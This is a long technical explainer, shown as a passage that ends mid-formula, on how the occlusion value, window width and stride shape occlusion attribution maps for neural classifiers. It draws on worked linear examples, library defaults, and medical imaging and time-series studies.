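# Choosing the Occlusion Value and Window Width in Occlusion Explanations of Neural Classifiers

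## How occlusion explanations work and the grey square of 2013

An occlusion explanation shows which parts of an input a neural classifier depends on for a particular prediction. A researcher covers a small part of the input, runs the classifier again and measures how much the output changes. If the probability of "dog" falls sharply when a square covers the dog's face but barely changes when the same square covers the lawn, the face gets a high score and the lawn a low one. Zeiler and Fergus (2013) introduced the method for image networks in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, using a grey square as the cover. Researchers now also apply it to tissue slides, text and electrical signals.

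Occlusion requires no knowledge of the network's internals, but the user must choose what values to put in the covered region and how large a region to cover at a time. The classifier does not determine either choice, and both can change the explanation.

### From an input to a map of scores

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one number for each category on a fixed list. An image classifier receives a photograph as a grid of numbers. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is 150,528 numbers, because each pixel has a red, a green and a blue intensity. The network passes these numbers through a series of layers and outputs one raw number per category, called the class score or logit. A last step, softmax, raises e to the power of each class score and divides each result by the sum of the results, which turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one.

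An attribution method takes one of those outputs and assigns every input feature, such as a pixel or a word, a number for its part in it. Laid out in the shape of the input, usually as a coloured overlay, the numbers form an attribution map. Occlusion builds its map like this:

1. Run the classifier on the intact input x and keep f(x), the class score or probability of interest.
2. Choose an occlusion value r, a window width and a stride (the distance the window moves between two steps).
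3. Put the window in one corner, overwrite everything under it with r, and run the classifier again.
4. Record the change in the output.
5. Move the window by one stride and repeat until it has crossed the whole input.
6. Give each pixel the average of the changes from all the windows that covered it.

With p for the set of features under the window, the recorded change is

$$\text{score}(p) = f(x) - f(x_{p \leftarrow r}).$$

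A positive score means that the output for the class fell when the region was covered, so the region had supported the class, while a negative score means that the output rose. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) writes the covered input as $x \odot m + \bar{x} \odot (1-m)$, where m is a mask of ones and zeros and ⊙ multiplies position by position. The input keeps its original values where the mask is one and takes the reference value $\bar{x}$ where it is zero. The masked region can have any shape and $\bar{x}$ can differ from pixel to pixel, so the notation is not limited to squares of a single colour.

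Averaging matters when the stride is smaller than the window, because the windows then overlap. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* (2026) moves a 5 by 5 pixel window one pixel at a time, so 25 windows cover each pixel that is not near the border. That pixel's score is the mean of the 25 drops in the probability of the correct class.

Each window position requires one forward pass (a run of the network from input to output), and the intact image requires one more. On a square image with side $N$, a window with side $k$ and stride $s$ fits in $(\lfloor (N-k)/s \rfloor + 1)^2$ positions. A 32-pixel window with a stride of 16 pixels takes 169 passes to cover a 224-pixel image, while a stride of one pixel takes 37,249. Occlusion is usually criticized for needing this much computation because methods that propagate an attribution backwards through the network need only a single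 sweep.

Step 1 also involves a less conspicuous choice between recording probabilities and recording class scores. Suppose a network has two classes with scores 5 and 3, so that softmax gives the favoured class a probability of 0.88. Covering a region leaves the 5 unchanged but raises the 3 to 5, so the probability falls to 0.50. A map built on probabilities assigns the region 0.38, while a map built on the favoured class's score assigns it 0. Both maps are correct for the quantity they track, but a reader who does not know which quantity was used can easily misread them.

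### Three photographs

Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether an image classifier finds the object in the picture or gets the right answer from the surroundings, for example by recognizing a boat by the water around it. They trained an eight-layer network on 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories from ImageNet, then the standard benchmark for image classification. The network took a 224 by 224 crop as its input. They moved a grey square across three test photographs and recorded the most probable class and the probability of the correct class at every position. They also recorded the total activity in one feature map of the fifth layer (the grid of responses from a single learned filter), choosing the map that responded most strongly to the uncovered picture.

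One photograph shows a Pomeranian, a small long-haired dog, with a ball. For most positions of the square the prediction stays "pomeranian". When the square covers the dog's face, the probability of that class drops steeply, and if the ball is still in view the prediction becomes "tennis ball".

In a photograph of a car with the correct label "car wheel", the strongest feature map responded to the lettering on the bodywork, but the probability of the correct class depended most on the wheel. The remaining photograph contained people and an Afghan hound. There the strongest feature map responded to the faces, but the class probability depended on the dog, which Zeiler and Fergus attributed to the classifier's use of many feature maps at once. The strongest response inside a network can therefore be a poor guide to what its output depends on, and occlusion has the advantage of measuring the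 output directly.

They concluded that the network does localise objects and does not merely exploit the scene. For these pictures the conclusion looks sound. The tennis ball is the most persuasive detail, because the ball was already in the picture and nothing about a plain grey square suggests "tennis ball". The background positions also work as a rough control, since the same grey square does little harm there. But a grey square on fur makes a different picture from one on grass, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of hiding the face from the effect of putting a grey square in the middle of a dog.

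Zeiler and Fergus used a more deliberate control in another experiment in the same paper. They took five frontal photographs of dogs, covered the same part of the face in each, and measured how consistently this changed the network's internal features across the dogs. At the fifth layer, their measure of inconsistency was 0.067 for the right eye, 0.069 for the left eye and 0.079 for the nose, compared with 0.107 for covers at random places. At the seventh layer the gap had nearly closed (0.068 to 0.069 against 0.073, with errors larger than the difference). Because the random places were also covered, the gap at the fifth layer reflects something about eyes and noses beyond the effect of covering any part of the image.

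Zeiler and Fergus do not give the size of the sliding square or the length of its steps, and they compare no other colour. These omissions mattered little for their own coarse question, which was whether the classifier relied on the object or the background. They matter far more when people read fine detail into the maps. For example, the manual page for *occlusionSensitivity*, a function in MathWorks' MATLAB programming environment, attributes a prediction of "golden retriever" to the dog's left eye and ear. At that level of detail, the colour and size of the occluding patch may determine which part appears most important.

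### Deletion by replacement

An occlusion explanation is meant to measure f(x without the face), but no such number exists for a standard network. The first layer of the 2013 network moves 96 filters, each 7 by 7 pixels, across the entire grid, multiplies every number under a filter by a learned weight, and adds the products. An empty cell would leave that sum undefined. Deleting the face therefore means replacing its pixels with other numbers, which the network processes exactly as it would process pixels from a camera.

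A flat grey square also adds four corners and four long edges to a photograph. When Zeiler and Fergus visualised their network's second layer, they found filters that respond to corners and to combinations of edge and colour. Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016), in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*, warned that a patch in a single colour might therefore affect the output in unpredictable ways. They report that the colour of the box affected the importance of the covered features in their experiments, but they give no figures. The occlusion function in their software library lets the user choose the colour or fill the box with random pixel values, as another group had done in 2014. Random values avoid a large flat surface with clean borders, but they look no more like part of an ordinary photograph.

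Such pictures are called out-of-distribution inputs. They are unlike those on which the model was trained, so its output for them may not be meaningful. A network still returns a number, often one that indicates high confidence, because its arithmetic works on any complete grid of pixel values. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics behind attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) call a model's behaviour on such inputs "extrapolation, not interpretation".

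Their survey includes a toy model, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, whose two features are equal in all the training data. At the input (1, 1), the output is 1. Hiding the first feature with a zero changes the input to (0, 1), a combination that never occurs in the training data, and the output drops to 0. The first feature's score is this drop of 1, and by symmetry the second feature also scores 1.

A second model, $g(x_1, x_2) = x_1^2$, agrees with f on every input with equal features, so no amount of such training data could distinguish the two. Yet g gives the first feature a score of 1 and the second a score of 0. Both results describe their own function correctly, but at points that never occur in the data, where training did not constrain the answer. It is therefore a matter of luck whether such a score reflects how the model treats ordinary inputs.

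The product model's two scores add up to 2, although hiding both features together lowers the output by only 1. Occlusion measures what one region adds when everything else is present, so it can count the same contribution twice when features work jointly.

Real images raise the same difficulty. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026), a review of explanation methods for microscope slides, warns that masking with zeros or solid colours gives misleading results because it creates tissue textures that do not exist in biology. A network may even be biased towards particular classes on masked images, whatever the mask hides.

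### Three weights and three values

It would be convenient if strange inputs were the whole trouble, because then a sufficiently well-behaved model would make the occlusion value harmless. A linear model shows otherwise. Let $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + w_3x_3$. Replacing feature i with r changes one term and leaves the others alone, so the occlusion score is

$$w_i x_i - w_i r = w_i (x_i - r).$$

Suppose the weights are w = (1, 2, −3) and the input is x = (0.9, 0.5, 0.1), which could be three brightness values from 0 (black) to 1 (white). The output is 0.9 + 1.0 − 0.3 = 1.6.

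| Occlusion value | Score of feature 1 | Score of feature 2 | Score of feature 3 | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0 (black) | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.3 | feature 2 |
| r = 0.5 (mid-grey) | 0.4 | 0 | 1.2 | feature 3 |
| r = 1 (white) | −0.1 | −1.0 | 2.7 | feature 3 |

With black as the cover, feature 2 matters most and feature 3 counts slightly against the prediction. With white, feature 3 supports the prediction most and feature 2 is the strongest evidence against it. The input and the model, a transparent weighted sum of three numbers, are the same in both cases. The formula also holds everywhere, so the difference doesn't come from a network's erratic behaviour on unfamiliar pictures. The scores differ because each measures the change in output relative to a different replacement value. Feature 3 is a slightly bright pixel with a negative weight, so it lowers the output a little compared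 with black but keeps it much higher than white would.

In the middle row, feature 2 has a weight of 2 and contributes 1.0 to the output, more than any other feature, but it scores exactly zero because its value equals the occlusion value. It would score zero whatever its weight. Sarpong and Commey list this behaviour among the standard axioms of additive attribution as missingness, which means that a feature equal to its reference value gets no credit. Occluding with black therefore gives a black pixel no credit, however much the classifier relies on that pixel being black.

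A neutrality test, which accepts r only if an input made entirely of r gives an output of zero, can't determine r here. The weights sum to zero, so f(r, r, r) = 0 for any r, and all three values pass. A neutral output fixes the sum of the scores, which is 1.6 in every row of the table, but not the individual scores.

### What the software does if nobody chooses

Anyone who runs a library with its default settings leaves these decisions to its programmers, and the defaults differ between libraries. Captum's *Occlusion*, Xplique's *Occlusion sensitivity* and MindSpore offer occlusion for general use, and MONAI offers it for medical images. The table compares their defaults with those of the MATLAB function. The last column gives the number of full windows that fit on a 224 by 224 image; the exact number of passes depends on how each program handles the borders.

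| Software | Occlusion value | Window width | Stride | Full windows at 224 × 224 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MathWorks | mean of the input, per colour channel | 20% of the input side (45 pixels) | 10% of the side (22 pixels) | 81 |
| Xplique | 0 | 3 pixels | 3 pixels | 5,476 |
| MindSpore | 0 | 1/32 of the side (7 pixels) | 1/32 of the side (7 pixels) | 1,024 |
| Captum | 0 | none; the user must supply it | 1 pixel | 49,284 for a 3-pixel window |
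| MONAI | fades to 0 at the window's centre | 16 pixels | 12 pixels (an overlap of a quarter) | 324 |

The MathWorks window covers 225 times the area of the Xplique window. The larger window could hide a dog's whole muzzle and the smaller one a few whiskers, and only a test would show whether the two maps peak in the same place. In XAITK, another toolkit, *SlidingWindowStack* defaults to a window of 50 by 50 pixels and steps of 20. According to the Xplique manual, very small patches multiply the computation and very large ones lose accuracy. Its worked example uses a patch of 10 by 10 pixels, a stride of 2 and a value of 0.5 instead of the defaults.

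Two occlusion explanations that both use zero may also be filling the window with different colours. If the pixels run from 0 to 1, zero is black. Many networks, including Zeiler and Fergus's, instead expect images with the training mean subtracted. For those networks, zero is the average colour, which for ImageNet is close to a uniform grey.

Preprocessing can accidentally turn a different operation into occlusion. *Growing a Neural Network in Breadth, Depth, and Time* describes a perturbation that adds slight random noise to normalised pixel values and then clips the result to the range from 0 to 1. After normalisation, every pixel darker than average is negative, so the clipping raises it to zero, the mean colour. The clipping outweighs the noise, as the paper acknowledges, and the procedure acts as a partial occlusion. It presumably hides dark detail far more thoroughly than moderately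 bright detail, so the resulting maps would partly show where the picture was dark.

By default, MONAI multiplies the covered region by a factor that is zero at the centre of the window and rises smoothly towards the border, so that no hard edge appears. It can instead fill the region with a constant, the mean of the patch or the mean of the image. MONAI's map shows the probability that remains when each region is covered, whereas the other programs show the drop in probability, so low values in MONAI's map mark the important regions.

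Sarpong and Commey write that a zero baseline, the most common default, is "almost always wrong" for image classifiers, and that a blurred or average image is more appropriate. The work they cite studied integrated gradients, a method that adds up gradients along a path from a baseline to the input, so it supports the claim about occlusion only by analogy. Their reason, that black pixels are features too, applies well to occlusion. They add that the average image can itself be highly atypical; real photographs are rarely uniformly grey.

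A user who knows the data can sometimes improve on a default, at least for window width. *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation* (2026) studies a classifier of faults in mains electricity and sets the window to 64 samples, exactly one cycle of the current, a natural unit that photographs lack. This is the shortest window that removes a full period of a repeating disturbance. A shorter one would leave part of the cycle in place and mix evidence of the fault with phase effects. The stride is an eighth of a cycle, or 2.5 milliseconds, which is shorter than the shortest type of event under study.

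### What authors should report

Sarpong and Commey's survey starts from the claim that "There is no assumption-free feature-attribution method." They sort attribution methods by five choices that define them:

- the value function, which fixes what it means for a feature to be absent;
- the reference, or what the input is compared with;
- the path from reference to input, for methods that follow one;
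- the perturbation distribution, or which altered inputs the model receives;
- the conservation rule, for methods that pass a fixed quantity back through the layers.

Occlusion requires a choice of reference and perturbations. On this view, the attribution in the linear example should depend on the baseline. That dependence becomes a failure only when researchers leave the baseline unstated or present their attribution as the canonical one. By the same reasoning, a disagreement between two methods is evidence about the model only to the extent that the methods share these choices.

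From this they derive a ten-item reporting checklist, which they offer as a proposal rather than an agreed standard. Under this checklist, researchers should state the model and the exact output they explain, such as class score or probability. They should also state what counts as a feature and how they processed the scores before display, including any smoothing, clipping or change of sign. They should describe the baseline, the rule for replacing absent features and the sampling design. They should give the axioms that the method satisfies and the computational budget, with random seeds if the method involves chance. Finally, they should report a check that the map changes when the model's weights are randomised, at least one measure of faithfulness and one of stability, and the known failure modes that apply.

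Measured against this checklist, the 2013 experiment does well on the model and the output but poorly on the cover, which it describes only as a grey square. The checklist itself has no item for window width or stride, so an author would have to report them under the definition of a feature and the sampling design. The survey's two worked examples, a tree-based credit model and an image classifier explained with integrated gradients, have no window to describe.

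Disclosing the settings also has a limit, however well the caption is worded. A caption that reads "mean grey, 45 pixels, stride 22" allows someone else to reproduce the map, but readers can't learn from it whether black at 30 pixels would have moved the hot spot from the eye to the ear. To find out, someone has to compute the second map, which takes another set of forward passes.

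## Occlusion values that are themselves evidence in medical scans and time series

A pneumothorax is a pocket of air between the lung and the chest wall, and it can appear as a dark region on a chest X-ray. If the occlusion value is black, covering the pocket replaces dark pixels with slightly darker ones. The image still has a dark region where lung should be, so the classifier's output may hardly change, and the map may give a low score to the region a radiologist would point to. The same black square over healthy lung could look like a second pocket of air. The probability of pneumothorax might then rise, and the map would mark the healthy tissue as evidence against the disease.

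The same difficulty arises in high-resolution manometry, which records swallowing. A catheter with pressure sensors measures how the oesophagus contracts, and software turns the measurements into an image. Several disorders show up as weak or missing contractions, which appear as low values, so zero carries information. On brain scans made with a contrast agent, however, tumours are mostly bright, so covering them with black does remove them.

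A flat square on a stained tissue slide resembles no tissue. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, a review, warns against such covers but also offers occlusion as a test of other explanations: if covering a highlighted tumour region lowers the prediction, the region has a causal influence on the model. A drop under a flat cover doesn't establish this, because the cover itself may cause the drop, as with the grey square on the dog's face. Covering tumour-free tissue with the same colour would be a control.

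### Basic and semantic missingness

Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) looked for a better reference for medical images. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* studies integrated gradients, not occlusion. Integrated gradients gradually changes a baseline image into the actual input and averages the output's sensitivity to each pixel along the way. It then multiplies each pixel's average by the difference between its input and baseline values.

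They distinguish two standards for a baseline $\hat{x}$. It satisfies *basic missingness* for a class y if the classifier's logit for that class is near neutral, which is what black, blurred and noisy images are supposed to achieve. It satisfies *semantic missingness* if it meets three conditions:

$$C_y(\hat{x}) \approx 0, \qquad \hat{x} \in \mathcal{M}, \qquad \|\hat{x} - x\|_2 \text{ is small.}$$

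Here $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of plausible images, so the baseline must look like a real scan, stay close to the scan x being explained, and lack the evidence for y. Geiger and colleagues call such an image a counterfactual, meaning the patient's scan as it might look without the disease.

The first condition is ambiguous. A logit of zero has no fixed meaning in a softmax classifier, because adding 5 to every class score leaves all the probabilities unchanged. The paper's notation also allows $C_y$ to be a probability, and a probability near zero means that the classifier confidently rejects class $y$, not that it is indifferent.

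The paper builds counterfactuals in two ways. The first uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a short list of numbers and reconstructs the image from them. The procedure adjusts those numbers until the classifier gives the reconstruction a 99% probability of being normal. The second uses a diffusion model, which adds noise to the scan and then removes it while steering the result towards the healthy class, without relying on the classifier. A baseline with a 99% probability of being normal is strong evidence of health, not a neutral value, and the explanation measures the scan's distance from it.

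Geiger and colleagues tested the baselines on 80 manometry images, 263 chest X-rays and 277 brain scans in which masks outline the diseased region. One of their measures is the share of the attribution that falls outside the outline, where lower is better:

| Baseline for integrated gradients | Manometry | Chest X-ray | Brain MRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (all zeros) | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.65 |
| White (all ones) | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.84 |
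| Blurred input | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.81 |
| Random noise | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Average of all healthy training images | 0.81 | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Counterfactual (diffusion) | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.60 |
| Counterfactual (autoencoder) | 0.72 | 0.88 | 0.61 |

A black baseline does much better than a white one on brain scans, where tumours are bright, and slightly worse on chest X-rays, where the disease can be dark. We would expect this if a baseline fails where it matches the disease. Manometry is an exception, because black does better than white even though several of the six classes consist of absent or reduced pressure. The other classes may account for this, but we can't tell from the averages.

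Relative to a black baseline, the best counterfactual reduces the share of attribution outside the outline by 15% on manometry and by 8% on each of the other datasets. These gains come from changing only the baseline, but 72% of the attribution still falls outside the outline on manometry and 85% on chest X-rays. The chest counterfactuals were also poor. By a distance computed from the classifier's internal features, diseased X-rays were 414 from healthy ones, and the autoencoder's "healthy" versions were still 388 away. Two sets of real healthy X-rays were only 21 apart. For brain scans, the autoencoder cut the distance from 1,240 to 291.

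A better test would use scans whose true healthy version is known. In the paper, the researchers created such scans by implanting a tumour-shaped object in healthy brain scans, which made each original scan the exact counterfactual. The attributions gradually worsened as the baseline moved from the original scan through the generated versions towards black. This supports the basic idea, at least for integrated gradients and for a disease that consists of one added object.

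All of these scores are higher when a map matches the outline, whether or not the map shows what the classifier used. If a network recognised pneumothorax partly from a drainage tube elsewhere in the picture, a faithful map would mark the tube and score lower as a result.

### Which findings carry over to occlusion

Integrated gradients multiplies by the difference between input and baseline, so it gives no credit to a pixel that equals its baseline, just as occlusion with black gives none to a black pixel.

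The ideal counterfactual for a patient's scan would be an image that differed from it only at the diseased pixels. Filling a window from that image would change nothing if the window missed the disease, so healthy tissue would score exactly zero. A window that covered all of the disease would score the full difference between the classifier's outputs for the diseased and healthy scans.

The numbers in the table do not apply to occlusion, because integrated gradients changes the whole image at once, whereas occlusion replaces one patch and leaves the rest of the diseased scan unchanged. The patch can leave a visible seam, and diseased tissue outside the window can keep the output high.

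Another experiment in the paper does resemble occlusion. Geiger and colleagues tracked the classifier's confidence as they replaced pixels in order of attributed importance, and as they replaced growing squares around the centre of each map. They used three fills: the mean of the image, the midpoint between its darkest and brightest values, and the pixel-by-pixel average of healthy training images. The results changed with the fill, and the researchers found no clear criterion for choosing among the three.

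They also included a reference map that marked only areas inside the disease outlines. Removing pixels in the order this map ranked them should have lowered the classifiers' confidence fastest, but it did not consistently. Either the classifiers used information outside the outlines or the strange images created by removing pixels caused much of the drop, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations. This is discouraging for occlusion maps of the same scans, because the same ambiguity arises at every window position.

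### Baselines on the decision boundary

In *Guidelines for the Choice of the Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods*, Morasso, Dolci and colleagues (2025) define a neutral baseline for two-class problems as one that lies on the decision boundary, where the network gives each class a probability of 0.5. The baseline should also be within the range of the data and be the boundary point closest to the input. The autoencoder's counterfactuals, at 99% normal, would not lie on this boundary.

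Their search for boundary points starts at a data point and checks which class the network predicts. It then picks a random training example of the other class and moves towards it, taking larger steps when the probability is further from 0.5. It repeats this until the probability is close enough to 0.5. They tested the procedure on synthetic data ranging from points with two features to 2,500 simulated brain images, each with 5,290 pixels, 53 of which carried information. On the two-feature data, the points it found coincided with the boundary computed by an exact method.

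The search seems to work, but a boundary point may not make a good baseline. The model with three weights from the previous section shows why. With w = (1, 2, −3), black, mid-grey and white all give an output of zero, so they all lie on the boundary, yet they give the features different scores. In general, the boundary for n features is a surface with n − 1 dimensions, so requiring a neutral output leaves an enormous number of candidates. Morasso and colleagues show this in their own two- and three-feature examples, where two points on the same boundary give different attributions for the same input.

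Their remedy is to take the closest point. For the input (0.9, 0.5, 0.1), whose output is 1.6, that point is about (0.79, 0.27, 0.44). The scores, which are the same for occlusion and integrated gradients when the model is a weighted sum, are

$$w_i(x_i - \hat{x}_i) = f(x)\,\frac{w_i^2}{\|w\|^2},$$

or 0.11, 0.46 and 1.03. None of them is negative, and none could be, because the formula squares the weights. Morasso and colleagues treat all-positive attributions as a mark of a good baseline, but in this model they follow from the geometry alone. The ranking also depends only on the weights, so every input that the model assigns to this class gets the same ranking. Feature 3, which lowered the actual output by 0.3, comes out as the strongest support for the prediction. They do advise reading the gradients and the distance from the baseline separately to recover the lost sign.

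The closest boundary point also depends on the units of measurement. If someone records feature 3 in units ten times smaller, its value becomes 1 and its weight −0.3. The model makes the same predictions, but that point moves and the scores become 0.31, 1.26 and 0.03, so feature 3 drops from first place to last. Pixels share a common scale, so the problem is milder for images than for a table that mixes ages with brain volumes.

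A more basic objection to using this baseline for occlusion is that its output is neutral only because its three terms, 0.79, 0.54 and −1.33, add up to zero. Occlusion inserts only one part of the baseline at a time, so the terms no longer cancel. Writing 0.44 into feature 3, for example, adds a term of −1.33 to the output, which is strong evidence against the class.

### Zero as the typical level of a class

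The usual occlusion value for a signal is zero, which is the average level of a series after standardisation (shifting and scaling it to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one). If a classifier separates recordings with a spike from flat ones, replacing the spike with zeros makes the recording flat, so the occlusion map highlights the spike. But a flat recording stays flat when part of it is replaced with zeros, so the map for "no spike" is blank even though the prediction depends on the whole signal being flat.

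Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions*, measured the size of such effects in real data. They studied methods for scoring attribution maps, which, like occlusion, replace values in a signal. They used four public datasets covering engine noise (FordA and FordB), sensor readings from chip production (Wafer) and household electricity use (ElectricDevices). They trained two networks, ResNet and InceptionTime, on each dataset and computed maps for 300 test signals per class with five attribution methods, including occlusion.

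They then replaced points in steps of 2% of the signal, up to half of it, once starting with the most important points and once starting with the least important. Each run gives a curve of the predicted class's probability, and the degradation score is the average gap between the two curves. A positive score means the points with high attributions mattered more, and a score near zero means the order made little or no difference.

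For InceptionTime on FordA, occlusion maps with zero as the replacement value had an average score of 0.205, the highest in that comparison. Baer and colleagues also computed a class-adjusted score of −0.001, which for two classes subtracts half the difference between the class averages from the average score. The two scores imply about 0.41 for one class and about zero for the other. On FordB, the adjustment lowered the score from 0.103 to 0.015, and class 0 signals barely responded to any of the six named replacement rules.

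They also tried nine constants from −2 to 2. The table gives class-adjusted scores for InceptionTime's occlusion maps at five of them:

| Constant | FordA | FordB | Wafer | ElectricDevices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −0.091 | −0.076 | −0.337 | −0.021 |
| 0 | −0.001 | 0.015 | 0.016 | 0.162 |
| 0.5 | 0.002 | 0.039 | 0.047 | 0.144 |
| 1 | 0.002 | 0.028 | 0.056 | 0.123 |
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.005 | 0.030 | −0.005 |

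The best constant is 0.5 for FordB, 1 for Wafer and 0 for ElectricDevices, while no constant helps much on FordA. The constants −1 and 1 are equally far from the average but clearly behave differently, so distance from the average is not all that matters. The adjusted score combines the quality of a map with its evenness across classes, so a low score can result from a problem with either.

Baer and colleagues suspect that the classifiers associate certain values with certain classes, so writing such a value into an "important" place could strengthen a prediction instead of weakening it. This is plausible, but their follow-up, *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025), complicates it. They built eight synthetic datasets of noisy signals, each with a single pattern at a known place. The pattern was a level shift,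 a pulse, a sine wave or a trend, and the classes differed only in its height (1 or 2) or its length (30 or 60 of 150 time steps).

Because they knew where the pattern was, they could check the maps directly. In seven of the eight datasets, the maps located the pattern better for the class in which it was taller or longer. For sine waves of different heights, ResNet's occlusion maps scored 0.68 for the tall waves and 0.31 for the low ones, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The degradation score was better for the other class in six of the eight datasets. The rank correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, so a good degradation score was a poor indicator of whether a map had found the pattern.

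Under the simplest version of the explanation, writing zeros over a tall wave should make it resemble a low one, so predictions of the tall class should be easier to disrupt. The scores show the opposite, though they pool replacement by zero with replacement by random noise. The dependence on class looks well supported, but its cause remains open. A blank occlusion map of a signal may mean that no region mattered or that the occlusion value resembles the predicted class. Baer and colleagues recommend reporting results by class and trying several replacement strategies that push predictions towards different classes, which would expose many cases of the second kind.

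### Letting a domain expert choose

For single measurements, a domain expert could avoid these failures by choosing a meaningful occlusion value instead of an arbitrary constant. Morasso and colleagues mention a classifier that separates Alzheimer's patients from healthy people by features such as the volume of the hippocampus, a part of the brain. A neurologist could replace a patient's volume with the average for healthy people of the same age. The score would then measure how much the patient's departure from that average affects the prediction.

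A normal value is harder to choose for images because it depends on location. Healthy lung and heart differ in brightness on an X-ray, so no single constant is normal everywhere. Averaging all healthy training images gives each pixel its own normal value, and Geiger and colleagues found that this average does slightly better than black on manometry and chest X-rays. On brain scans it does much worse, with 83% of the attribution outside the outline against 65% for black. The researchers suggest that generic healthy images differ too much in structure from the individual patient. These results again come from integrated gradients, but they show that a medically sensible reference can perform worse than an arbitrary one.

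Even a well-chosen occlusion value shows only which parts of a scan matter relative to that value. Filling each window with normal lung, for example, shows which parts make the scan look diseased rather than normal to the classifier. Clinicians often want to know this, but it is less useful for telling two grades of a disease apart, where the relevant reference is the other grade. If the classifier calls a patient healthy, filling each window with healthy tissue changes very little, so the map is nearly blank and does not explain the classification. Explaining it would require a reference that contains disease, and the expert would have to decide which disease to include and where.

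The expert's knowledge of the body also doesn't establish how the network will respond to an occluded patch. A flat patch with the average brightness of healthy lung has no ribs, vessels or texture, so a classifier may treat it as a foreign object. Adding that structure requires a procedure that uses the rest of the scan, such as the generative filling described in the next section.

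## Filling the hidden region with plausible content

When part of a photograph is missing, some contents are far more likely than others to have been there. A gap in a lawn probably held grass, perhaps a ball, and almost certainly not a uniform grey square. A researcher can therefore hide a region by filling it with many possible contents, running the classifier on each completed image and averaging the outputs. This is called marginalisation, and it requires choosing a probability distribution over possible contents instead of a single neutral value.

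### The value of an incomplete input

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, compared 26 explanation methods by asking, among other things, how each one evaluates a model on part of its input. Let S be the set of visible features, $x_S$ their values and $\bar{S}$ the hidden features. The classifier f needs every feature, so a method has to supply a second function, $F(x_S)$, that assigns a value to the visible part alone. Three versions matter here:

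- With a constant occlusion value r, $F(x_S) = f(x_S, r_{\bar{S}})$. The hidden features always take the same values.
- With marginal averaging, $F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}[f(x_S, X_{\bar{S}})]$. The hidden values come from randomly chosen examples, whatever the visible part looks like, so a gap in the lawn may receive a piece of sky or of a bus.
- With conditional averaging, $F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$. The hidden values come only from examples that match the visible part.

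In each case the occlusion score of the hidden region is $f(x) - F(x_S)$.

Covert and colleagues also require that F stay the same when the hidden values change. Blurring doesn't meet this requirement, because a blurred mountain still looks like a mountain. MONAI's default fade doesn't meet it either, because it leaves traces of the original image near the window's border.

A model with two features shows how far apart the three versions can be. Suppose $x_1$ and $x_2$ are always equal: both are 1 in half of the data and both are 0 in the other half. The model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, so it does not use $x_2$ at all. The input is (1, 1) and the output is 1. Now hide $x_1$:

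- A constant of 0 gives the input (0, 1) and an output of 0, so $x_1$ scores 1.
- Marginal averaging draws $x_1$ without regard to $x_2$ and gets a 0 half the time. The average output is 0.5, so $x_1$ scores 0.5.
- Conditional averaging uses only examples with $x_2 = 1$, and in all of them $x_1$ is 1 too. The average output is still 1, so $x_1$ scores 0.

Conditional averaging gives no credit to the only feature the model uses, because the visible feature already reveals the hidden one's value. Hiding both features together gives a score of 0.5 under either kind of averaging.

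Covert and colleagues nevertheless favour conditional averaging, and their reason comes from probability theory. A classifier's output approximates the probability of a class y given the whole input. It is natural to read $F(x_S)$ as the probability of y given only the visible part, but the rules of probability then leave no freedom:

$$p(y \mid x_S) = \sum_{x_{\bar{S}}} p(x_{\bar{S}} \mid x_S)\, p(y \mid x_S, x_{\bar{S}}).$$

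The right-hand side is conditional averaging. Covert and colleagues prove that this is the only way of extending the model to incomplete inputs that is consistent with the distribution of the data. Filling with a constant r is consistent only with a distribution in which the hidden features always equal r. Filling with the mean agrees with conditional averaging if the features are independent and the model is linear, but neither condition holds for a neural network that classifies photographs.

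Conditional averaging still involves a baseline, though the user no longer picks it. For a linear model, the score of feature i is

$$w_i\,\big(x_i - \mathbb{E}[x_i \mid \text{visible features}]\big),$$

which is the formula from the first section with the constant r replaced by the value that the surroundings predict. A black pixel in a white field can now get plenty of credit. A black pixel in a black field gets none, as it would with a black occlusion value.

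### Prediction difference analysis

Nobody knows the conditional distribution of photographs, so a practical method has to approximate it. Zintgraf, Cohen and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Network Decisions*, did this for a sliding window. They built on prediction difference analysis, which Robnik-Šikonja and Kononenko had introduced in 2008. The original version hides one feature at a time and draws its replacement from that feature's overall distribution, as if the features were independent. Neighbouring pixels are anything but independent, so Zintgraf and colleagues hid square patches and drew replacements that suited the surroundings. Their procedure goes like this:

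1. Place a window of 10 by 10 pixels on the image and a larger square of 14 by 14 pixels around it, which leaves a border two pixels wide.
2. Draw a possible content for the window, given the pixels in the border.
3. Paste it in, run the classifier and note the probability of the class. Do this for 10 draws and average the probabilities.
4. Compare the average with the probability for the intact image.
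5. Repeat for every window position and average the overlaps, as in ordinary occlusion.

The draws in step 2 come from a multivariate normal distribution over patches, which is fully described by the mean of every pixel value and the covariance of every pair. Write w for the 300 colour values in the window and b for the 288 in the border. The expected content of the window is then

$$\mathbb{E}[x_w \mid x_b] = \mu_w + \Sigma_{wb}\Sigma_{bb}^{-1}(x_b - \mu_b),$$

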